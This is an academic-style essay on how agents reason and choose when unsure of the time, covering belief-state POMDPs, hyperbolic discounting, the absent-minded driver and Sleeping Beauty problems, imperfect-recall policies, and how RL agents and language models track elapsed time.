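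The belief state is all the agent needs to keep from its history. If two different histories lead to the same belief and one step is left, each action has the same expected reward after either history, because the expected reward is the average of *R*(*s*, *a*) under the belief. With two steps left, each action also gives the same probabilities for the next observation after either history, and each observation then leads to the same updated belief, so the one-step argument applies again. The same reasoning extends to any number of steps. Kaelbling and colleagues credit this result to earlier work, including Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). Because of it, the POMDP can be treated as an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs.

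Kaelbling and colleagues concede that the rewards in this new MDP look odd, since the agent seems to be rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state. However, the agent cannot gain reward by choosing optimistic beliefs, because the update rule determines what it believes. If its model of the world is correct, its expected rewards are correct too.

An agent often doesn't need a full belief state. *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning* (Mahajan, 2020) defines an information state as a summary of history that the agent can update step by step and use to calculate the expected reward and predict the next observation. The can-collecting robot without a gauge could use just the number of searches since its last full charge. An agent that cares only about a deadline can often treat all clock readings after the deadline as the same.

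The backward induction argument assumes that the agent has a single objective. Fixed-start weights give it one even if they depend on clock time, because the modeller can multiply each reward by the weight for the clock reading in *s*. An agent with sliding weights can use the same belief state to predict what will happen, but its present and later selves will disagree about what to do.

### What a clock reading is worth

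Suppose that someone switched an agent off for either 1 hour or 8 hours, with equal chances. When the agent comes back on, it sees daylight. It knows that it would see daylight with probability 0.3 after 1 hour and 0.9 after 8. The belief update gives 8 hours a probability of

0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

The agent can attempt a task that earns a reward of 10 if fewer than 5 hours have passed. Attempting it subtracts 2 from the agent's reward either way. The agent assigns a probability of 0.25 to fewer than 5 hours having passed, so attempting the task is worth 0.25 × 10 - 2 = 0.5 on average. Declining is worth 0, so the agent should try. An agent that acted only on the most likely time would assume that 8 hours had passed and would decline.

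With a reliable clock, the agent would attempt the task only if 1 hour had passed, for a gain of 8. It gives this a probability of 0.25, so checking the clock before deciding has an expected value of 2. The reading is worth up to 1.5, because it has a 0.75 chance of preventing an attempt that would lose 2.

| Chance that only 1 hour has passed | Best value without the clock | Value with the clock | Worth of the reading |
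|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.875 | 6.75 | 7.0 | 0.25 |

The clock is most useful to the agent when the chance is 0.2, where it is indifferent between trying and declining, rather than at 0.5, where it is most uncertain about the time. Before the agent looked outside, the chance was 0.5 and it would have attempted the task. Darkness would have raised the chance to 0.875, and the agent would still have attempted it. Looking outside was therefore of no use to the agent, even though seeing daylight changed its belief a lot.

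Kaelbling and colleagues explain the general pattern geometrically. The value of any fixed plan is a straight line when plotted against the agent's belief. Here, declining is a flat line at 0, and attempting the task is a line that rises from -2 to 8. The best available value follows the higher line, so it bends upward at a belief of 0.2. An observation can move the belief up or down from its old value, which raises the average best value if the possible new beliefs fall on both sides of a bend. Daylight and darkness both leave the belief on the same side, so observing which one it is doesn't raise the average.

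A second clue can be valuable even when the first was not. Suppose a mug of coffee is also on the desk. Independently of the weather, it is cold with probability 0.3 after 1 hour and 0.9 after 8. Having seen daylight, the agent puts the probability of a cold mug at 0.75. A cold mug would lower the chance that only 1 hour has passed to 0.1, and the agent would decline the task. A warm mug would raise that chance to 0.7, and attempting the task would be worth 5. Touching the mug first therefore has an expected value of 1.25, compared with 0.5 for going straight to the task.

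Finding out the time also takes time. A POMDP doesn't separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because every action can do both. If fetching a clock took more than four hours, the agent would miss the deadline even if it had been off for only one hour.

People seem to combine an inner clock with outside evidence in a similar way. Ahrens and Sahani (2011), in *Observers Exploit Stochastic Models of Sensory Change*, proposed that people judge how long something lasted partly by how much the scene changed, given how fast natural scenes usually change. In their experiments, flickering noise that changed at an unnatural rate biased people's judgments, and noise with natural statistics made those judgments less variable, as they had predicted.

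### A debtor that may go bankrupt

An agent that misjudges the time can also appear to have inconsistent preferences. Suppose a company owes the agent money and offers it $100 today or $110 tomorrow. If the company goes bankrupt before paying, the agent gets nothing. The agent has no other reason to want the money early. The risk of bankruptcy is a constant rate λ per day, which the agent does not know. Its initial beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2.

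If λ were known, the company would survive for *t* days with probability e^(-λ*t*). The agent has to average these exponential curves over its beliefs, which gives

5/(5 + *t*) = 1/(1 + *t*/5).

These weights are hyperbolic, and Schultheis and colleagues interpret them in the same way. According to *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, Peter Sozou derived this result in 1998.

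After *n* days without a bankruptcy, the agent's estimate of λ is 1/(5 + *n*), so it falls from 0.2 per day at the start to about 0.03 on day 30. The probability that the company survives one more day therefore rises from 5/6 to 35/36.

| When the agent compares | Value of $100 | Value of $110 a day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On day 0, for payment on day 0 or 1 | 100 | 91.7 | $100 |
| On day 0, for payment on day 30 or 31 | 14.3 | 15.3 | $110 |
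| On day 30, knowing that 30 days have passed | 100 | 106.9 | $110 |
| On day 30, believing that it is day 0 | 100 | 91.7 | $100 |

The agent that keeps count shows a static reversal on day 0, but on day 30 it still waits for the $110, as it planned. The agent that has lost count treats every day as the first and takes the $100. To an observer, it looks exactly like an agent with sliding hyperbolic weights, but its goal is still to get as much money as it can on average. It chooses differently because it has lost 30 days of evidence about the company.

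The agent needs only a rough idea of the date. The two options are equally good on day 5 and waiting is better after that, so an agent that knows at least a week has passed will choose correctly. If the agent knew from the start that λ was 0.2, it would not need the date, because the $110 would be worth about $90 every day and it would always take the $100. Schultheis and colleagues note that exponential survival is the only memoryless kind, meaning that the time already survived does not affect the time to come.

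An agent that knows it has lost count of the days can treat the date as unknown and estimate it from what it observes. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the agent got its only offer on day 0 or day 30, and the agent can't tell which day it is. It sees that the company is still solvent, which was certain on day 0 but had only a 1 in 7 chance on day 30, so it should put a probability of 7/8 on day 0. Waiting is then worth $93.60, so the agent should take the $100. It should pay at most about 87 cents to look at a calendar.

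Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, generalizes the debtor example. Suppose that someone weights a future reward by the chance of surviving to receive it, multiplied by a pure impatience factor that depends only on the delay. Provided the person updates the chance of survival correctly, their choices are time-consistent if and only if the impatience factor is exponential, whatever the pattern of risk.

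Lattimore and Hutter's columns of weights show why. Let *S*(*t*) be the chance, judged at the start, of surviving to time *t*. Once the person has survived to time *k*, their chance of surviving to *t* is *S*(*t*)/*S*(*k*). Updating therefore multiplies every remaining weight by the same number, 1/*S*(*k*), so the new column is proportional to the old one. Any inconsistency has to come from the impatience factor, and Strotz had already shown that only an exponential factor avoids it.

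The account is less convincing for human mortality, because the yearly risk of death rises with age after childhood. Halevy answers that people differ in frailty and do not know how frail they are. Someone who survives learns that they are probably less frail than they thought, so their perceived risk can fall if this effect outweighs ageing.

### Reversals that come from waiting

Sozou's model explains why people are more patient about distant choices, but not why they change their minds as the date approaches. Dasgupta and Maskin argue in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that it predicts the opposite. In an example they take from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, someone in February would rather spend seven hours on their taxes on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but puts it off as 1 April approaches. In Sozou's model, the person discounts because the chore might disappear,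 for instance if Congress repeals the tax. When the chore is still there in late March, the person should think it less likely to disappear than before and be even more determined to finish early. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that "hyperbolic discounting" has two meanings in the literature. It can refer to a comparison between a near choice and a distant one, or between two moments as a single choice approaches.

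They offer another explanation for the second kind, in which the uncertainty is about when a reward will arrive. In their example, a blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush but not both, and the blackberries are worth 1.5 times as much. The raspberries are most likely to ripen on day 10 and the blackberries on day 20, but each bush also has a 4 per cent chance, as judged at the start, of ripening on any given earlier day. Crows may come and eat all the berries, at a constant rate of 0.1 per day.

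Under Dasgupta and Maskin's formula, the blackberries are worth 0.56 on day 0 and the raspberries 0.47. Most of the blackberries' value comes from the chance that they will ripen early. If neither bush has ripened by day 8, the raspberries are at most two days away and worth 0.83, while the blackberries may be twelve days away and are worth 0.75. A bird that can choose again should then switch to the raspberries. This reversal is not inconsistent, because the bird now knows that neither bush ripened in the first eight days. If each bush always ripened on its most likely day, the bird would never switch, since the steady risk from crows would affect both bushes alike.

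A bird that lost count and believed it was still day 0 would stay with the blackberries. Losing count would keep the bird from changing its mind when it should, whereas in the debtor example it makes the agent change its mind when it shouldn't. An observer therefore can't tell from a reversal alone whether an agent's preferences are inconsistent. Someone who waits 15 minutes for a bus and then takes a taxi that was there from the beginning doesn't necessarily have inconsistent preferences. *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence* mentions the explanation that people keep updating their beliefs about how long they will have to wait.

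An agent and its observer may also measure time differently. Suppose that an agent discounts with γ = 0.9 per hour but does not know whether its steps all take 1 hour or all take 8, and considers both equally likely. Its weight on a reward *t* steps ahead is the average of 0.9ᵗ and 0.43ᵗ, since 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. One extra step of delay multiplies the weight by 0.67 at first but by 0.90 ten steps later, so an observer who counts steps will find that the agent's discounting is not geometric, although it is geometric in hours. Human time perception may have a similar effect. According to *Time, Self, and Intertemporal Choice*, Ray and Bossaerts assume that people discount by a "biological time" that varies randomly relative to calendar time. Choices that are consistent in biological time can then look inconsistent to an observer who uses a calendar.

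### Krueger's objection

In an objection to Shah, Krueger argued that a designer can put only an impression of the current time into the state, not the time itself. A belief state is a precise form of that impression, and an agent that has one can be fully time-consistent without ever knowing the time.

An optimal plan in an MDP stays optimal as the agent carries it out. The usual argument for this also works when the plan depends on observed histories instead of states, because any improvement after one history would also have improved the original plan. The argument requires a single objective, reliable memory and correct updating, but not a clock. The agent that sees daylight and then touches the mug may switch from attempting the task to declining it, but it is still following its original optimal plan, which included declining if the mug was cold.

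Uncertainty about the time therefore does not by itself change what an agent wants. Krueger's example of AIXI supports this, since AIXI can count its steps and still be inconsistent. Krueger concluded that the problem "exists regardless" of whether the agent can tell the time, which is correct, but it also means that ignorance of the time is not the source of the inconsistency.

Giving an agent a reliable calendar can test which problem it has. On day 30, an agent that has lost count will use the calendar to work out that the company is probably safe, and will wait for the $110. An agent that takes the $100 because it discounts hyperbolically, always measuring delay from the present, will still take it.

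Armstrong's test, whether an agent would pay to restrict its later options, does not distinguish an agent that loses count of the days from one with sliding weights. Suppose an agent knows on day 0 that it will have lost count by day 30. It expects to take the $100 then, which is worth $14.30 to it on day 0, although the later payment is worth $15.30. It would pay up to about a dollar to lock in the later payment, and so would a sophisticated agent with sliding weights. But the agent that expects to lose count would pay just as much for a calendar, which would be useless to the agent with sliding weights.

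Krueger's worry still applies to performance. An agent that acts on an impression of the time performs worse than one that can read a clock, and the value of a clock reading measures the gap. The gap is larger if the agent's model is wrong. In a polar summer, where the sun never sets, daylight provides no information about the hour, but an agent that kept the figures 0.3 and 0.9 would still conclude that 8 hours had probably passed. A designer who gives an agent goals tied to dates therefore has to care about how well it keeps time, even if its preferences are consistent.

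Krueger also called the problem indexical, because it concerns which moment is now. Halpern distinguishes a run, which is one complete course of events, from a point, which is a run together with a time, and compares points to the philosopher David Lewis's centred worlds. A belief state covers this part of the problem by assigning probabilities to the current state, including the clock reading. If the agent knows its step count, the calculation is straightforward. Each run contains exactly one moment at which the agent has taken, say, 40 steps, so that moment gets the run's probability, though the agent may be unsure whether the clock then reads noon or midnight. If the agent didn't know its step count, several moments in a single run might look the same to it, and the run's probability would not determine how likely each of them is to be the present.

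## Agents that cannot tell earlier moments from later ones

An agent that has lost count of its steps may meet the same observation several times in one run and be unable to tell the occasions apart. Game theorists call this absentmindedness, an extreme form of imperfect recall, which is any forgetting of earlier observations or actions. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) describes an absentminded player as one who forgets even how many actions they have played. The argument that an agent with a single objective never has reason to abandon its best plan depends on reliable memory. An agent that lacks it can still seem to reverse its plan, even if its preferences never change.

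### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the standard example. Someone in a bar is planning a midnight drive home. The second highway exit leads home, with a payoff of 4. The first leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0, and passing both leads to a motel, with a payoff of 1. The driver knows that at either exit they won't be able to tell which one it is or remember whether they have already passed one.

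If the driver can't randomise, they have to do the same thing at both exits. Exiting gives 0 and driving on gives 1, so the best plan is to drive on. But a driver who follows this plan and reaches an exit is as likely to be at the second as at the first, so exiting now seems to offer an even chance of 4, an expected payoff of 2. But a driver who would exit here would also have exited at the first opportunity, so this must be the first exit and they should drive on, which brings back the argument for exiting.

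Suppose instead that the driver can continue with some probability *p* at each exit. They get home with probability *p*(1 - *p*) and reach the motel with probability *p*², so the plan is worth

4*p*(1 - *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* - 3*p*².

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Now the driver reaches an exit. Every trip passes the first exit and two-thirds of trips reach the second, so the odds are 1 to 2/3, which gives a probability of 3/5 for the first exit. The driver reconsiders *p*, assuming that the new value will apply at this exit and at any later one. From the first exit, the rest of the trip is worth 4*p* - 3*p*², and from the second it is worth 4(1 - *p*) + *p* = 4 - 3*p*. The average is

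3/5 × (4*p* - 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 - 3*p*).

This is highest at *p* = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 at *p* = 2/3. The driver therefore seems to have a reason to exit with twice the planned probability.

Piccione and Rubinstein stress that this differs from the usual kind of time inconsistency. The driver cares about the same payoffs on the road as in the bar, and learns nothing by reaching an exit, since that was certain to happen. Changing the plan would also be a mistake by the driver's own standards, because a plan with *p* = 1/3 is worth only 1 when judged from the bar.

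The driver would then revise the plan again. Someone who plans to continue with probability 1/3 should put probability 3/4 on being at the first exit, which makes the best *p* 1/2. In general, a driver whose beliefs assume *p* will recalculate it as 2/3 - *p*/2, so the plan moves from 2/3 to 1/3, 1/2, 5/12 and so on, and settles at 4/9. The expected payoff of this plan, calculated at the bar, is about 1.19. It is the only plan that passes Piccione and Rubinstein's test of time consistency, so the plan with the highest expected payoff at the bar fails.

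### Choosing for one exit or for both

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the example contains no inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one exit can choose only what to do there and has to take their behaviour at the other exit as given, for example that they would continue with probability 2/3, as planned.

| Action now | Worth at the first exit (probability 3/5) | Worth at the second exit (probability 2/5) | Average |
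|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue | 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

The driver is indifferent, so has no reason to depart from the plan. Continuing would be better if the planned probability of continuing were below 2/3, and exiting would be better if it were above. Piccione and Rubinstein described the same approach in their original paper, partly because of discussions with Aumann. Like sophisticated planning, the approach treats the agent as a series of selves, but these selves all want the same thing.

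The driver is indifferent at *p* = 2/3 because that is the best plan from the bar. If the driver plans to continue with probability *p*, continuing on one occasion is worth (4 - 6*p*)/(1 + *p*) more than exiting. The numerator is the slope of 4*p* - 3*p*², the plan's value from the bar, so it is zero at the best plan. In a draft, *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) objects that the reply works only for particular payoffs and fails if the first exit also leads to a motel worth 1. But the driver is then indifferent at *p* = 1/2, which is again the best plan from the bar.

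The reply depends on the driver being able to randomise. If only the two deterministic plans are available, neither is stable. If the plan is to drive on, exiting once looks worth 2 instead of 1. If the plan is to exit, this must be the first exit, and driving on once would lead home. Aumann and colleagues considered this case uninteresting. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their answer to the many responses, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) think the paradox is strongest here, because a driver may have no way to randomise. The same is true of a program that always gives the same output for the same input.

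It is also unclear how the driver can be sure of continuing with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Schwarz points out that a driver who is indifferent between all the options knows they would be equally indifferent there. Aumann and colleagues answer that the driver coordinated the two choices in the bar, before setting out. Their argument shows that the driver can keep to the best plan, but not that a driver without a plan would find it. In another response, Gilboa left out the planning stage and modelled the driver as two agents, either of whom might be the first to reach an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein note that this game has an extra equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. It is worth 2, which no plan in the original problem can achieve.

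The most disputed premise is that the driver controls only the present exit. Piccione and Rubinstein ask why the driver should treat a change of mind as a one-off when they will face identical circumstances later. The same question divides causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, from evidential decision theory, which also counts what the act indicates about the agent's other acts. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023), an evidential agent assumes that if it deviates now, it also deviates whenever it faces the same observation, which is true of a program with a fixed policy.

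But it does not justify changing *p* to 1/3. That calculation changes *p* at both exits while keeping the probability of being at the first exit at 3/5, a figure that presupposes *p* = 2/3. If the belief changes along with *p*, the value becomes

2(4*p* - 3*p*²)/(1 + *p*),

which is highest at about *p* = 0.53. This is still not the best plan, and the formula shows why. The denominator is the average number of exits the driver reaches per trip. The driver is maximising the average payoff per exit reached, so trips that reach both exits count twice. (Trips that count only once end at the first exit and pay nothing, which is why the numerator is exactly double the value of the plan.) What the driver wants is the highest average payoff per trip.

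### Counting exits or counting trips

The figure of 3/5 comes from counting exits. Over many trips, three-fifths of the exits the driver reaches are first exits. The driver could instead count trips, dividing each trip's probability equally among the exits it reaches. A third of trips end at the first exit. The other two-thirds reach both exits, so half of their probability goes to the first, giving it a total of 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein described both methods and had no firm view on which was right.

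Aumann and colleagues' reply works only if the driver counts exits. If the driver assigned a probability of 2/3 to being at the first exit, continuing once would have an expected payoff of 5/3 and exiting once 4/3, so the driver would depart from the plan.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, defend counting exits with an example about betting. A passenger is in a car that leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two exits, which the passenger can't tell apart. A lottery ticket costs $30 and pays $100 if the car passes both exits. At the start, the chance of this is 1/4, so the ticket is worth only $25. Yet a passenger who buys a ticket at every exit gains $5 per trip on average, because they always hold two tickets when they win. They would break even at a price of $33.33, so at an exit they should put a probability of 1/3 on passing both, which is the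 probability they get by counting exits.

The argument is convincing when the agent decides separately at each exit, as the passenger does with each ticket, but less convincing when one choice settles what happens at both. Suppose the driver counts trips and thinks their choice of *p* applies at both exits. Every trip reaches at least one exit, so being at an exit does not rule out any trip, and the value of choosing *p* is still 4*p* - 3*p*². Schwarz argues for counting trips on these grounds.

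| What the driver thinks they are choosing | How they form beliefs | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| This exit only | count exits | keep to 2/3 |
| This exit only | count trips | continue for certain this time |
| Both exits | count exits | change to about 0.53 |
| Both exits | count trips | keep to 2/3 |

Tewolde and colleagues credit Oesterheld and Conitzer with showing that the best advance plan is always an equilibrium for both a causal agent that counts occasions and an evidential agent that counts runs. The apparent reversal comes from pairing one agent's way of choosing with the other's way of forming beliefs. If the driver can't randomise, only the evidential agent still preserves the plan, because it compares driving past both exits, worth 1, with taking the first, worth 0.

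A driver who counts exits still values the same plan at 4/3 in the bar and 8/5 on the road. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) accepts that this evaluation is time-inconsistent but concludes that the driver only appears to be at risk of abandoning the plan.

### Sleeping Beauty and knowing the time

The same disagreement about beliefs arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, giving her a drug in between to make her forget the first waking. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads?

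One answer is that the probability of heads is 1/2. Beauty thought so before the experiment, and she knew that she would wake up, so she has learned nothing. The other answer is 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of the wakings would follow heads. The philosopher Adam Elga gave a further argument for 1/3. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely. The three possible wakings must therefore have the same probability, and only one of them follows heads.

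Both answers have awkward consequences. Halpern imagines a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time, with 9,900 wakings after tails. By Elga's reasoning, Beauty should wake up about 99 per cent sure of tails, although she was nearly certain of heads beforehand and always knew she would wake. If she instead gives heads a probability of 1/2 in the original problem, divides the probability of tails equally between the two days and then conditions on its being Monday, her probability of heads rises to 2/3, even if the researchers don't toss the coin until Monday night. Halpern replies that being told it is Monday is different from its being Monday. In a model where the researchers sometimes tell her the day, someone who defends 1/2 can still give heads a probability of 1/2 after hearing that it is Monday.

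Betting does not settle the matter, because the result depends on how often the bets pay. If Beauty earns $1 for each correct guess, always guessing tails earns $1 on average and always guessing heads earns 50 cents. If she can earn only $1 per experiment, both guesses earn 50 cents. Halpern also discusses a set of bets from Hitchcock that seems to refute the answer of 1/2:

- Before the experiment, Beauty pays $15 for a bet that returns $30 if the coin lands tails.
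- At each waking, she pays $10 for a bet that returns $20 if it landed heads.

Someone who always gives heads a probability of 1/2 considers every bet fair, but loses $5 either way. She loses $15 and wins $10 if the coin lands heads, and wins $15 and loses $10 twice if it lands tails. Halpern constructs a similar set against someone who answers 1/3, using bets that pay once per experiment.

But Beauty accepts Hitchcock's bets only if she treats each waking as a separate choice and divides her beliefs by runs, one of the combinations that also misled the driver. If she realises that accepting now means accepting at every waking, she will refuse the second bet, because it gains $10 after heads and loses $20 after tails. Someone who answers 1/3 will also refuse it, because she expects to lose.

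Halpern attributes the dispute to ignorance of the time rather than forgetting. In a synchronous system, where agents always know the time, an agent with perfect recall can update its beliefs by ordinary conditioning. In an asynchronous system, it also needs a rule for runs that contain several moments it can't tell apart. The answer is 1/2 if the agent divides a run's probability among those moments, and 1/3 if it gives each moment the run's full probability and then rescales so the total is 1.

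To show that memory loss is not essential, Halpern changes the story so that Beauty stays awake but has no sense of time passing. The experiment lasts one round after heads and two after tails. The same question arises even though she forgets nothing.

However, an agent can be unsure of the time without the dispute arising. In another of Halpern's examples, a prisoner has two clocks, one an hour ahead of the other, and thinks each is equally likely to be right. The light will go out at midnight if a fair coin, already tossed, landed heads. When the clocks show 11:30 and 12:30 and the light is still on, the prisoner can rule out the case where the coin landed heads and the later clock is right. Three equally likely cases remain, and the coin landed heads in one of them, so the probability of heads is 1/3. Both methods give this answer because each run contains only one moment with those clock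 readings. Halpern proves that the methods agree exactly when every run the agent considers possible contains the same number of indistinguishable moments. They disagree about Beauty and the driver because some of the possible runs in those examples contain one such moment and others contain two.

One advantage Halpern sees in dividing each run's probability is that an agent with perfect recall then changes its beliefs about which run is happening only by conditioning. With the other method, Beauty's belief moves from 1/2 to 1/3 when she wakes, although she could predict the change. This violates the Reflection Principle, which requires a person's present belief to lie within the range of beliefs they expect to hold later. Aumann and colleagues accept such changes as harmless. In their example, a passenger is right to refuse a ticket at the start and buy one at the first exit, because the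 passenger knows only that they are at an exit, and it could be the second, where the ticket is a bargain.

### Policies without memory

In reinforcement learning, a policy is memoryless if it chooses actions using only the current observation. Such a policy doesn't require the agent to forget anything. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) shows that an absentminded negotiator behaves the same as one who chooses a single rule for accepting offers in advance. Similarly, a trained network without memory or a clock applies one rule at every moment. If training scores whole episodes, it evaluates policies from the start, as the absentminded driver does when planning in the bar, so what the agent should believe at an exit doesn't matter.

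An agent that cannot tell earlier moments from later ones sometimes does better by acting at random. Piccione and Rubinstein prove when this can happen, using a proof they trace to Isbell (1957). If an agent never gets the same observation twice in one run, the value of its policy is a linear function of the probabilities it uses at that observation. A linear function is highest at an endpoint, so some deterministic choice is at least as good as any random one. If the agent can get the observation twice, the value may contain terms such as *p*², where *p* is the probability of an action, and the best *p* may lie between 0 and 1.

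In the trap that Pardo and colleagues used to study time limits, acting randomly helps an agent without a clock when there are two steps, but not when there are more. The agent can stay put for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 at every further step. With two steps, always staying and always jumping both give a total of 0. Jumping with probability 1/2 gives 1/4 on average, because a quarter of the time the agent stays once and then jumps. With three or more steps, any chance of jumping makes the average negative, because the agent is too likely to jump early.

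An agent that can count its steps never needs to randomise, whatever else it forgets, because no two moments in a run look the same to it. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) rules out absentmindedness by assuming that players know how many actions have taken place. With a step counter, the driver would continue once, then exit and get 4. But a counter does not solve every problem of forgetting. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, an agent that is not absentminded knows something it will later forget, so it wants to change its plan while it still remembers.

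Memoryless policies can perform fairly well. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites earlier work in which such policies came within 20 per cent of the best achievable value in 60 per cent of the problems in a large benchmark. The best memoryless policy is hard to find, however. An algorithm can find the best plan for a single agent with perfect recall in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree. Tewolde and colleagues show that with imperfect recall the problem is NP-hard, even if the tree is only three moves deep and every decision looks the same to the agent. It remains NP-hard without absentmindedness, so a step counter does not make the search easy in general. The value of a policy is a polynomial in its probabilities, as in the driver's 4*p* - 3*p*². Any polynomial can arise from some decision problem, and a polynomial in many variables can have many separate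 peaks.

A more modest aim is to find a policy that the agent has no reason to change on any single occasion. Tewolde and colleagues prove that for a causal agent that counts occasions, these policies are exactly those that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum, so an algorithm can look for them by gradient ascent. Such a policy may be far from the best. In one example, the agent earns 5 for going left, then right, then choosing X. It earns 1 for going right immediately and then choosing Y, and nothing otherwise. It can't tell its first move from its second, and when it chooses between X and Y it doesn't know how it got there. It also has a useless third move, C.

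| Policy | Value | Stable for a causal agent that counts occasions? | Stable for an evidential agent that counts runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right with equal chances, then X | 1.25 | yes | yes |
| Always right, then Y | 1 | yes | yes |
| Always C, planning X | 0 | yes | no |

An agent that always plays C gains nothing by deviating once, because earning the reward of 5 takes both a left and a right move. An evidential agent assumes that it would deviate on both occasions, so it would switch to mixing left and right. But it can still get stuck on going right and choosing Y, because improving on that policy requires changing its choices at two observations at once.

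Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, built the first set of benchmarks for such problems. Some involve AI systems that must forget private data after handling it. Others involve simulated safety tests, where an AI system that can't tell a test from real use must also forget whether it has already been tested. On 61 problems, a commercial solver that guarantees the best policy if it finishes did finish only on tiny ones. Gradient methods handled much larger problems, but a family of algorithms called regret matching was usually faster still, often by orders of magnitude. Regret matching keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the agent's current mix of actions, and chooses among actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. Its policies were at least as good as those from gradient descent and often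 better, although neither method guarantees the best policy.

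## How well trained agents keep track of time

An agent without memory or a clock can still tell moments apart if it can move. If its movements keep changing what it observes, its latest observation can indicate how long it has been moving.

### Agents that make their own clocks

Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, found that agents could keep track of time in a task adapted from experiments on people and monkeys. The agent looks at a cross in the middle of a screen. A red cue flashes, and a yellow one follows 10 to 100 frames later, or about 0.2 to 1.7 seconds. The agent must then wait for the same length of time before moving its gaze to a target. It earns a reward only if its wait is close enough to the interval between the cues.

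The agents with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, learned the task almost perfectly and could also reproduce intervals that had not come up in training. They kept time by counting up and then down. The overall activity of their memory units rose steadily between the red cue and the yellow one, then fell back to its starting level over the same length of time. An agent whose memory network kept its random initial connections learned the task just as well, so the memory itself did not need training.

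Other agents had no memory and chose each eye movement from the current frame alone. They still learned the task, but more slowly and less accurately. After the red cue, the agent's gaze moved along a fixed path. When the yellow cue flashed, the gaze switched to another path that ended at the target. The longer the first interval had been, the further the gaze had travelled and the longer the rest of the route took. Since the network kept nothing from one frame to the next, it could store the elapsed time only in the position of its gaze.

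Deverett and colleagues call this behavior "autostigmergy", after stigmergy, in which animals coordinate by changing their shared surroundings. They compare it to how rats in one experiment timed an interval by going through a fixed routine of movements. Autostigmergy is a clearer example of external memory than what OpenAI's Roboschool robot does.

In *Chronocooked*, Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a simulated kitchen. In one task, the agent puts an onion in an oven and has to take out the soup once a fixed time has passed, but nothing in the kitchen shows how long the soup has been cooking. Trying to take it out too early carries no penalty, so an agent could succeed without keeping time by trying at every step. Pednekar and colleagues therefore recorded when each agent started trying.

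Recurrent agents with enough memory did the timing tasks well and showed some control over when they first tried the oven. Agents without memory had limited success even on the basic tasks, possibly because the kitchen is at most five squares by three, which leaves an agent few positions to use for tracking time. In another task, where agents sorted intervals into short and long, the recurrent agents' answers followed a curve shaped like the one for people. However, Pednekar and colleagues found no quantitative evidence that the agents timed intervals the way people do.

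### Language models without a clock

The text a language model reads does not include the time unless someone puts it there. Many language models now work as agents, which can also use tools such as a search engine or a command line. An agent can fail to keep time because it has no clock signal, misreads the signal, or reads it correctly but does not act on it. Adding timestamps helps only if the signal was missing.

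Without a clock, a model could still count its tokens. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models treat the length of a text as a measure of time. But a token count is a count of steps, and steps vary in duration. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on a home graphics card. The model can't detect which of these it is running on. The length of a user's message is an even worse guide to elapsed time, since the user may have spent ten minutes on one sentence or pasted in a whole document.

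Garikaparthi asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as fixing a bug or writing a summary, and then timed how long they took.

| Model | Median estimate ÷ actual time | Correlation between estimate and actual time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | -0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |

The paper's main finding, that models overestimate how long they take by a factor of 4 to 7, applies only to the two OpenAI models. The two small open models tended to underestimate, and their estimates had no significant relationship to the actual times.

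Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take longer. This was easy on random pairs, because writing code usually takes longer than writing a summary. On 26 pairs chosen to defeat such rules of thumb, the models were right between 46 and 58 per cent of the time. GPT-5 got only 2 of 11 pairs right when the task labelled as harder was faster, which Garikaparthi takes as evidence that it judges duration by apparent difficulty. But if four models guessed at random, the chance that at least one would do this badly is about one in eight.

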